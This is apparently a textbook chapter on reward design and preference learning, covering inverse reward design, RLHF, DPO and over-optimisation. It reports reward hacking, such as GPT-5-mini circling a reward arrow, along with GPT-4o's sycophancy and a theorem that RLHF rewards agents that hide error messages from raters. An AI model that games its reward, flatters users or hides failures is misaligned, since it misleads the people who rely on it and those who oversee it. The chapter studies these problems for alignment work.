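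$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

where $P(w)$ is its probability before anyone saw the proxy.

Suppose the training map has a dirt path to the target and a shortcut that saves four steps but crosses three cells of grass. Each step costs 1 point. The designer either doesn't mind the grass or minds it at 2 points a cell. Compared with the dirt path, the shortcut is then worth either 4 points or $4 - 6 = -2$. To keep the sum short, suppose she could write only two proxies, one for each route, and she writes the one that sends the robot along the dirt. With $\beta = 1$,

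$$P(\text{dirt proxy} \mid \text{grass is free}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{4}} = 1.8\% \qquad P(\text{dirt proxy} \mid \text{grass costs 2}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} = 88\%$$

If both candidates were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she minds the grass is now 98%. The numerator is 1 in both fractions, so the change from 50% comes entirely from the normalising constant $\tilde Z$, which measures how well she could have done with other proxies.

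No route on the training map crosses lava, so every term of these formulas multiplies the lava weight by zero. Lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 are therefore each as likely as before, whatever number the proxy gives to lava. The ambiguity that makes it hard to infer goals from choices is useful here, because it shows which parts of the reward function the designer's work did not determine.

### Two ways to avoid the full sum

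The normalising constant is hard to compute because each of its terms requires a plan for the robot under a different proxy. With 20 weights and ten possible values for each, computing it exactly would require $10^{20}$ plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations.

The first adds up the terms for a random sample of proxies. Including the candidate $w$ itself in the sample improved the results.

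The second sums over routes $\xi$ instead of proxies:

$$\hat P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \left(\frac{e^{w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{\int e^{w\cdot\phi(\xi)}\,d\xi}\right)^{\beta}$$

The fraction in brackets is the maximum-entropy formula for the probability of a demonstrated route with feature counts $\tilde\phi$. Raising it to the power $\beta$ has the same effect as seeing $\beta$ such demonstrations. In practice, the method works as follows:

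1. Plan in the training environment with the proxy as the reward function.
2. Record the feature counts of the resulting behaviour.
3. Run maximum-entropy inference as if the designer had given $\beta$ demonstrations with those counts.

If $\beta$ is 5, the proxy counts as five imagined demonstrations. A developer who has more trust in the designer's skill sets a higher $\beta$, so the proxy counts as more demonstrations.

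As this reading shows, the central assumption is that a proxy specifies only which behaviour is good in the training environment. That is reasonable if the designer never thought about lava, but it discards information if she deliberately wrote a penalty for lava and had none on the training map to test it.

### Planning for the worst case

The probabilities don't yet tell the robot where to go. Suppose that in a new environment, a route over two lava cells saves four steps worth 1 point each. The three lava weights give these scores, compared with the detour:

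| Lava weight | Two lava cells | Steps saved | Score for crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −20 | 4 | −16 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| +10 | 20 | 4 | 24 |

A planner that maximises the expected reward uses the average weight, which is 0. It scores the crossing at 4 and drives over the lava, so all the work of estimating the uncertainty has made no difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights $w_i$ from the posterior probabilities and choose the route with the best worst case:

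$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{i}\; w_i\cdot\phi(\xi)$$

This risk-averse, worst-case planner scores the crossing at −16 and takes the detour. SeqRejectron, which stops a car when its validators disagree, uses disagreement among policies similarly, but the planner can look for another route instead of stopping.

The same caution makes the robot avoid a pot of gold. If the training map had no gold, the reward weight for gold could also be −10, 0 or +10, and the planner assumes −10. The engineer can't correct this by rewarding gold in the proxy, because the inference ignores any weight that had no effect on the training map.

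The worst case also depends on what the planner compares each route with. The table sets the detour at zero. If we set the crossing at zero instead, the detour scores 16, −4 and −24 for the three weights. Its worst case is −24, so the planner drives over the lava. This choice doesn't affect a planner that uses the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the robot's starting position, the average feature counts from training, and the range of routes available. The training counts worked best, and in effect made the robot fall back on behaviour like that in training. The researchers suspect this was because the test maps usually offered routes similar to those in training, so another reference point might be better elsewhere.

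A planner can take the worst case over a whole route or separately at each step. Suppose one sampled set of weights gives −10 to lava and +10 to ice, and another gives the reverse. A route that crosses one cell of each scores 0 under both sets, so its worst case as a whole is 0. Taking the worst case at each step gives −10 for each cell, or −20 in total. The step-by-step version was much more reliable in the tests in "Inverse Reward Design", probably because a limited sample is unlikely to include a single set of weights in which every unfamiliar terrain is bad.

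### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot moves in four directions. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava in each of four conditions.

In the first, the robot had a separate feature for each kind of terrain, including lava, but the designer had never seen lava and so had no reason to choose its weight carefully. The table shows this case.

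The second represented reward hacking, in which a machine scores well on its proxy in a way the designer did not intend. The robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to the first sensor and like the target to the second. A proxy that relies on the second sensor sends the robot into the lava. But a reward function that relies on the first would have produced the same behaviour in training, so it is just as likely to be correct. The worst-case planner therefore heads for a target that both sensors recognise.

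The other two conditions were more realistic because the robot had no feature for lava. It observed 50 numbers for each cell, whose averages and spread depended on the terrain. In the raw-observation condition, the researchers fitted a linear reward function to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrain, scored at 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Many different sets of 50 weights can match the scores for three kinds of terrain but give very different scores to a fourth. In the classifier condition, software first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy reward depended on the label.

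The robot touched lava less often with inverse reward design and worst-case planning than when it followed the proxy literally, and the benefit was clear for both side effects and reward hacking. Results were similar with raw observations and ready-made features, but all the methods did much worse with the classifier. This is partly because a single lava cell mislabelled as a target is enough to attract the robot. A classifier that had never seen lava and assigned its three labels at random would have an 87% chance of labelling at least one of five lava cells as a target.

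The classifier also made the inference harder, because the robot's imagined training behaviour depended on the labels, while the candidate reward functions were weighted sums of the raw numbers. The method had to find weights that reproduced this behaviour and also estimate how uncertain those weights were.

These experiments show that the method can work when its assumptions hold. No person wrote the proxies, which were random in the first two conditions and preset in the others. The experiments compared the method only with a robot that took the proxy literally, so they don't show whether inverse reward design is better than simply avoiding unfamiliar terrain. The case of the two sensors suggests one possible advantage, because each sensor's reading is familiar by itself and only the combination is new. A detector that checked the sensors separately would miss the danger.

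### One reward function for each environment

Some evidence does come from people. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used the same observation model to make reward functions easier to write. Normally, a designer tunes one reward function until it works in every training environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner and colleagues let her write a separate reward function for each, then combine them:

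$$P(w \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i)$$

Thirty people recruited online adjusted sliders for a robot on a grid, and 60 did so for a simulated arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Across both tasks, working on one environment at a time took 51.4% less time on average than working on all of them together. In new environments, the results had 69.8% less regret, which is the reward a robot loses by not following the best possible plan. On the grid, the inference also improved reward functions that people had written for all the environments together.

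The advantage depended on how easily the task could be divided. It largely disappeared when every map contained all five kinds of terrain, because people then had to weigh all five against each other every time. The time saved was significant with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine.

Participants saw the route they were supposed to produce, so the study tested how well people can express a given goal, not whether they would forget about something like lava. The formula also assumes that each reward function is independent evidence. If a designer repeats a mistake from one map to the next, the method counts it several times and gives it more weight.

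### Asking about poorer options

A finished proxy shows which behaviour the designer thinks is best in training, but not how she would rank the alternatives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) gives the example of a traveller who wants a program to book flights. She likes low prices, but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. On the training list, the best choice is a $7 direct flight. She adds a penalty for stopovers, sees the program choose that flight, and thinks she has finished. The next time, the program books a cheap overnight flight, because she forgot to penalise those.

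Under their method, she would have chosen between two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. Of the flights on the training list, one gives its highest score to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but her preference for the daytime flight shows that she minds flying overnight.

Small questions like this can reveal much more than one large choice. Picking the best of ten possible reward functions has only ten possible outcomes, but enough pairwise comparisons can distinguish between about 3.6 million rankings. After each answer, the method updates its probabilities with the formula for inverse reward design. It then chooses a question whose answer is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the intended reward function were known. The second condition rules out questions whose answers are uncertain only because the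 designer would answer at random.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this on lists of 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a grid with 20 hot and cold objects. With 10,000 candidate reward functions, small random questions led to less regret than the original method after as few as five answers, though the original did better at first. With up to a million candidates and 20 questions, well-chosen questions did even better and often identified the intended reward function completely. The method could also infer reward functions with hundreds of interactions between features from questions about only simple weighted sums.

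Simulated designers gave all the answers and made mistakes exactly as the method assumed, with $\beta$ set to 0.5 for both the designers and the method. The results therefore don't show how well the method works when its model of people is wrong. The method also can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from training. If the training map has no lava, every lava weight leads to the same behaviour, so comparing reward functions on that map can't reveal how the designer values lava.

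### Showing her new environments

The designer therefore has to see new environments as well as new questions. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the machine propose these environments. After each version of the reward function, the method looks for an environment where the designer's next revision would be most informative about what she wants. It often picks environments where the current version fails.

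The researchers tested the method on a simplified driving task in which a car had to merge into the leftmost lane. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution wrote reward functions from six features and revised them over four rounds. The reward functions they wrote with this method led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, than those they wrote for random environments or ones that looked difficult. Some of the most useful roads looked easy. On one road with only two other cars, the current reward function led to a crash. In other cases, the car narrowly missed something without breaking any of the seven rules the researchers had written to count violations.

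The machine can only propose environments that its simulator can produce, so if nobody built lava into the simulator, the machine will never show the designer an environment with lava.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) groups the environments that a robot meets in use into batches. The designer compares reward functions in every environment of a batch, and the method uses the answers to update the probabilities of the reward functions before the next batch. The robot plans cautiously until the designer answers.

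Liampas tested his method in simulations on a 12-by-12 grid, with simulated designers again answering the questions. It found the exact reward function after 30, 15 or 10 answers, depending on the size and number of batches, and needed about 40 when each new batch introduced features that earlier ones had lacked. His version of Mindermann and colleagues' method, which used a single environment, came close to the best possible performance after about 50 questions but never found the exact reward function. He chose questions for both methods in a way that takes little compute, so Mindermann and colleagues' best version might have done better.

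Liampas also compared ways of being cautious. The most successful took the average reward at each step and subtracted the variance, which measures how much the candidate reward functions disagree. Unlike planning for the worst case, this method depends on the units of reward. In the lava example, the variance is about 67 for each cell, so the penalty for crossing two cells is far larger than the 4 points the shortcut saves, and the robot takes the detour. If every reward were a hundredth as large, the designer's preferences would be the same, but the total penalty would be 0.013 and the shortcut would save 0.04, so the robot would cross the lava.

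Liampas's cautious planners kept to safe routes while the robot was still uncertain, and they earned much less reward. In the extreme, such a planner can stay in safe places and ignore the goal, which he calls "blindness to success". This is another case of the pot of gold problem, and the robot can't do better until it gets the designer's answers.

### Mistakes in plain view

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer is simple. It treats her errors as independent noise, whereas real designers may overlook the same kind of thing every time.

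Suppose a shortcut on the training map saved four steps but knocked over a vase. The designer checked only how fast the robot arrived, and kept a proxy reward that made it take the shortcut. With $\beta = 1$, the model gives a 98% probability that she would write such a proxy if vases don't matter to her, but only 0.2% if her true reward subtracts 10 points for a broken vase. Starting from even odds, the method then assigns a 99.7% probability to her not minding broken vases. If the worst-case planner draws 100 reward functions, there is a 78% chance that none of them penalises breaking the vase.

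Inverse reward design therefore protects much better against things that were missing from training than against things that were there but that the designer didn't notice. A developer who uses it has to know what the designer checked, as well as which environments she used.

Inverse reward design also needs its candidates to include something close to the intended reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used only linear reward functions, and warned that these would probably fail if the robot described terrain by its colour. For example, pure yellow is equal parts red and green, so if the reward is a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values, a yellow target must be worth as much as red lava and green grass together. No choice of weights can make the target good and both of the others bad. The method would then spread its probability over reward functions that were all wrong,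 and even planning for the worst of them might not make the robot cautious in the right place.

The methods also have to solve many planning problems, which is easy on a small grid but hard elsewhere. He and Dragan's method plans for every combination of candidate reward function and candidate environment. A thousand reward functions and a hundred environments would require 100,000 plans before each new proposal. This was practical for them because their simulated cars followed simple equations that a computer could solve in large batches. They consider it an open question how to combine the method efficiently with reinforcement learning, where finding the behaviour for even one reward function can take a long training run.

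### Language-model agents

Researchers have rarely applied inverse reward design to language-model agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly cite the idea as background or address the same problem in other ways.

In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), a language model uses a user's stated preferences to write extra reward functions as code. The model does the designer's job, and its reward functions could also leave out lava, as hers did. Inverse reward design could in principle treat the model's code as a proxy, but it would need a realistic account of the mistakes language models make when writing rewards.

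*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also aims to avoid relying too heavily on a proxy. A common way to improve a chatbot's answers is to generate several and return the one a scoring network rates highest. As the number of answers grows, the true quality of the chosen one first rises and then falls, because the selection increasingly favours answers that the scorer overrates. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the point at which to stop. It limits how strongly the system optimises the proxy, whereas inverse reward design estimates what the proxy was meant to capture.

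The problem persists in language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four models in text versions of grid worlds that score an agent on both a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off an arrow that gave a reward, instead of going round the course. It scored 12.66 on the hidden measure, for which the researchers roughly estimate a maximum of about 45. The prompts did not state the goal, but this only partly explains the failures. Telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, while a version of the same model that reasons at length scored 48.42 without being told.

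The boat race would also be difficult for inverse reward design, which assumes that a proxy reward works well in the environment the designer wrote it for. If she wrote the reward for this course, and an agent that follows it goes back and forth over one arrow, the method would infer that going back and forth is roughly what she wanted.

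## Preference learning from comparisons

Anyone who watched the boat go back and forth over one arrow would see that it wasn't racing, even if she couldn't write a reward function that ruled out this behaviour. Preference learning uses such judgements. A person compares two outputs, such as two clips of a simulated robot or two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. A network learns from many of these choices to score outputs, and a policy then learns to produce outputs that score highly.

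Judging an output can be much easier than producing it. A reader can often tell in seconds which of two summaries misses the main point, but would need several minutes to write a good one. Some behaviour is hard for anyone to demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a person's.

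Comparisons can also make a system better than the people it first copied. If a model produces the same mixture of good and bad summaries as those people, the best of 16 will on average beat 94% of the human ones. Training on a judge's choices makes summaries like the best one more common, and the judge can then compare the new summaries with one another. Progress stops when the judge can no longer tell which is better, so the method is limited by people's ability to judge work rather than their ability to produce it.

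### From choices to scores

Most methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which dates from 1952. If outputs A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, with the rationality parameter set to 1. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Chess ratings are similar, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

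The network that learns the rewards is called a reward model. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, its training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, it predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if she chooses A and 1.31 if she chooses B. Training then raises the score of the answer she chose and lowers the score of the other. As with the next-token loss, surprising choices have more effect. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score has a magnitude of 0.27 if she chose A and 0.73 if she chose B.

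The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change them. Like other Boltzmann-rational models, the formula assigns almost no probability to a mistake when one option is far better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, so their model never gives an option more than a 95% chance of being chosen.

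### An hour of judging backflips

Christiano and colleagues brought the method to modern neural networks by running three processes at the same time:

1. A policy acts in a simulator or game, and reinforcement learning trains it on the reward model's scores.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the policy, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far.

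On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons and no access to the true reward function performed nearly as well as policies trained on that function. On seven Atari games, the results with 5,500 comparisons were mixed. The policy never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the policy trained on comparisons did better than one trained on the game's score. Early in training, a policy rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores, but the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

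Raters needed three to five seconds for each comparison. The researchers estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, a task with no existing reward function, in less than an hour using 900 comparisons.

People had to keep comparing clips throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and nobody corrected it when the policy began to play differently.

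### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Applied to language models, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3, which had only learned to continue web text, into a model that follows instructions, called InstructGPT. They went through four steps:

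1. **Fine-tuned start.** About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 trained to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Comparisons.** For another 33,000 or so prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Ranking four answers gives six comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.
3. **Reward model.** A copy of the fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings. It had a new last layer that outputs a single number.
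4. **Optimisation.** The language model answered prompts from a third set of about 31,000, and the reward model scored the answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a policy in small steps, then made high-scoring answers more likely.

In the last step, the model doesn't simply maximise the reward model's score. It maximises

$$r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

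where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned start and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model becomes 1,000 times as likely to give a certain answer as it was at the start, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, that answer loses 0.69 points. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the start, which researchers use to measure how far the model has drifted. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from answers like those of the starting model, and its scores for very different text may be meaningless.

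Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They also preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time over a model trained only on the demonstrations, which is better evidence than the first result that comparisons add something to imitation. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training made it worse at some standard language tests, but mixing pretraining text into the last step reversed most of the decline.

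These figures reflect the tastes of a small group. The contractors had passed a screening test and followed OpenAI's instructions, but they agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Newly hired contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as strongly as those who had. But Ouyang and colleagues say they trained the model on the preferences of particular people, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not on human values in general.

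### Training without a separate reward model

RLHF involves training several networks and generating new answers throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the language model on the comparisons directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same goal of a high reward with a penalty for drift. For any reward function, the policy that best meets this goal is

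$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

This policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. When $\lambda$ is 0.5, if two answers were equally likely at the start and one has a reward 1 point higher, that answer becomes 7.4 times as likely as the other. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it is impractical because it requires adding up a term for every possible answer.

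Rafailov and colleagues avoid the calculation by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels out. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

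$$-\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The reward is now implicit in how far the model has moved from its starting point. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, a model that has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one predicts the rater's choice with only 53% confidence. Reaching 73% requires the ratio between the two probabilities to grow by a factor of 22,000. An answer's probability is a product over its tokens, so for a 200-token answer this takes a change of only about 5% per token.

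The researchers tested DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's summaries won about 61% of comparisons with human-written ones, and PPO's won 57%. The starting model had learned from human-written summaries, so by this measure both methods had surpassed the people it learned from. On news articles, which were not in the training data, DPO won only 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries, and PPO won 26%.

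### AI judges and written principles

Learning from comparisons remains common. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) describe learning a reward model, explicitly or implicitly, as a typical part of a language model's later training. Learning from comparisons is most useful for tasks such as writing a letter of condolence, where there is no final result to check.

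People no longer make all the comparisons themselves. They can instead write a rubric and have a language model use it to judge pairs of answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used this method to make a chatbot less harmful. Using a model is cheaper than hiring raters, and anyone can read the rubric, though they can't tell from it how the model will judge a particular answer.

AI judges also have biases. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which summary was better, it preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. When they also asked which was more concise, its overall results came closer to people's. With that prompt, it agreed with people on 67% of the comparisons between DPO and PPO, about as often as people agreed with one another (65%). The wording of a judge's prompt can therefore affect what a model learns from its judgments.

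Companies combine several such sources. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* reproduces part of an April 2025 statement by OpenAI about how it trains its models. OpenAI said it teaches them to apply the principles in its Model Spec, a public document, partly by using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

### Over-optimisation

In over-optimisation, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. HedgeTune is a remedy for over-optimisation that limits how many answers a system chooses from.

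When the researchers kept the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the start, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, it gives:

| Answers to choose from | Drift $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 2 | 1.00 |
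| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The formula, chosen using results for up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall that followed a slightly different formula.

Random errors in the scores explain part of this. If the errors vary as much as the true quality, about half of an unusually high score will be error. But with simple random errors, the true quality would still rise with the score, just more slowly. Since the gold score eventually fell, the reward models must have had other kinds of error.

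Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than guessing. The drift penalty didn't improve the gold score for a given amount of drift, so it had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

How far a policy can safely drift depends on how many comparisons the reward model has learned from. Aouad and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, the true gain over the starting policy is at most

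$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the answers' true quality, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further drift adds risk but can't raise this limit. Collecting more comparisons raises it very slowly. Even if every answer suited every prompt, going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 would raise it by less than 3%.

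The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is an independent random draw, so comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third. Real reward models do generalise from one answer to another, which is why they are useful. Even so, a law of this form closely fitted the results of experiments in which a reward model with 70 billion parameters took the place of people, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from it.

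Developers can also average several reward models, or give an answer a lower score when the models' scores for it differ. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which both measures reduced over-optimisation. Another study they cite found the same rise and fall in methods like DPO, so removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem.

### Flattery

Raters tend to like being agreed with, so a model trained on their choices can learn to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. In existing comparison data, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

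The best-known case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter account, adds that some testers had found the model slightly "off", though they had not been explicitly told to look for flattery. OpenAI went ahead because users in a trial had liked the new version. The trial measured much the same thing as the new reward, so it was unlikely to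 reveal that the reward was wrong.

The problem extended beyond one update. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of seven model families. When a user simply stated a wrong belief, the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the comparisons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three large collections, taking into account whether the user was right. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many comparisons were tied, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that such data can push a model to agree in particular cases but do not teach flattery in general.

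A small bias in the data can still have a large effect on the model. Suppose a reward model gives an extra 0.1 points to answers that agree with the user, and the starting model agrees 10% of the time. With $\lambda$ at 0.02, the formula for the best policy gives an optimised model that agrees 94% of the time. The comparisons could therefore still be a cause of the model's tendency to agree with users, even though their bias was found to be small on average.

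OpenAI restored the older version and promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change the model's training and standing instructions to steer it away from flattery. Testers can check for flattery by asking the same question with and without stating an opinion. During training, raters could check whether the user is right before comparing the answers, though this would lose some of the speed that makes comparisons attractive.

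### What raters cannot see

Raters can judge only what they are shown. The usual reward functions for the robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used penalize large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Raters can't see torque in a video, so the researchers removed the penalty, which was harmless in this case. A developer whose raters can't see a security flaw can't drop the security requirement in the same way.

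For example, an agent that installs software might fail 30% of the time and be rated only on its log. If raters give 1 point to a log without error messages and 0 to a log with them, the agent averages 0.7. It could raise its average to 1 by hiding the error messages, but 30% of installations would still fail.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that standard RLHF encourages this kind of behaviour. Compared with a policy that is truly best but doesn't look it, a policy that only looks best to raters must lead them to overestimate its results more, give up some real performance so that they underestimate its results less, or both. The paper calls the first deceptive inflation, which the agent commits when it hides errors. It calls the second overjustification, which an agent would commit if it spent an hour producing evidence of a job it had already done well.

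The theorem concerns fully optimised policies, so it does not show how often real training reaches that point. Raters who can run the program or read the complete record are harder to mislead. But nobody can check every step of a long task, and standard RLHF keeps the same incentive as long as raters cannot see something that matters.

### Training a new policy on an old reward model

Ng and Russell hoped that developers could transfer a reward function to other learners as a definition of the task. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this for reward models in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They trained a policy and a reward model together, as Christiano and colleagues had, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch.

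In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the new policies often did badly. Giving the first policy more training during reward learning, with the same number of comparisons, made that policy better but the new ones worse. A well-trained policy runs well in nearly every clip, so the reward model is trained on few examples of the steps between falling over and running. A new policy has to start with those steps, where the reward model's scores are least reliable.

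The error was visible in a simpler task, where an agent earned points for staying in the inner of two rooms. The first policy rarely went outside, and the reward model sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards there, which led new policies to go outside. With a single reward model, some new policies did better than the original, but almost as many earned close to nothing. With the average of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original. If the five models make independent errors, averaging them cuts the typical error by more than half, so a false reward is less likely to exceed the real one.

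McKinney and colleagues caution that their environments are simple and that the same remedy may not work at a larger scale. Language model training usually starts from a fine-tuned model that already gives sensible answers, so its early outputs are less likely to differ from the reward model's training data than the early behavior of a robot that moves at random. The general precaution is to train a new policy on a reward model before relying on that reward model elsewhere, because the original policy can succeed even if the reward model hasn't captured the task.

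### When raters disagree

Even raters who see everything and answer honestly may want different things. Suppose that 60% of them strongly prefer answer A and 40% strongly prefer answer B. The reward model sees that A wins 60% of the time and learns a difference of

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.4$$

This is a weak preference that none of the raters has. The reward model would learn the same number if they were all nearly indifferent and slightly favoured A. Optimisation then makes the behaviour one-sided. If the two answers were equally likely at the start and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the optimised model gives A about 98% of the time, so the 40% of raters who prefer the other answer almost never get it.

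Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Here, the missing information is who the rater is. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

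Comparisons record which answer a person prefers, but not by how much. If a piece of information is worth 100 points to the 20% of people who need it and makes the answer 1 point worse for everyone else, including it adds 19.2 points on average. The reward model still learns to score answers without it higher, because 80% of raters prefer them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from such comparisons, however many there are. The ranking is correct if the hidden context, which here is whether a rater needs the information, acts like random noise that is distributed the same way for every answer.

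They also prove what the reward model learns instead. It ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average chance that an answer beats the others. This is a well-known voting rule with well-known faults. Here is an example with three answers:

| | 60% of raters | 40% of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B |
| Middle | B | C |
| Worst | C | A |

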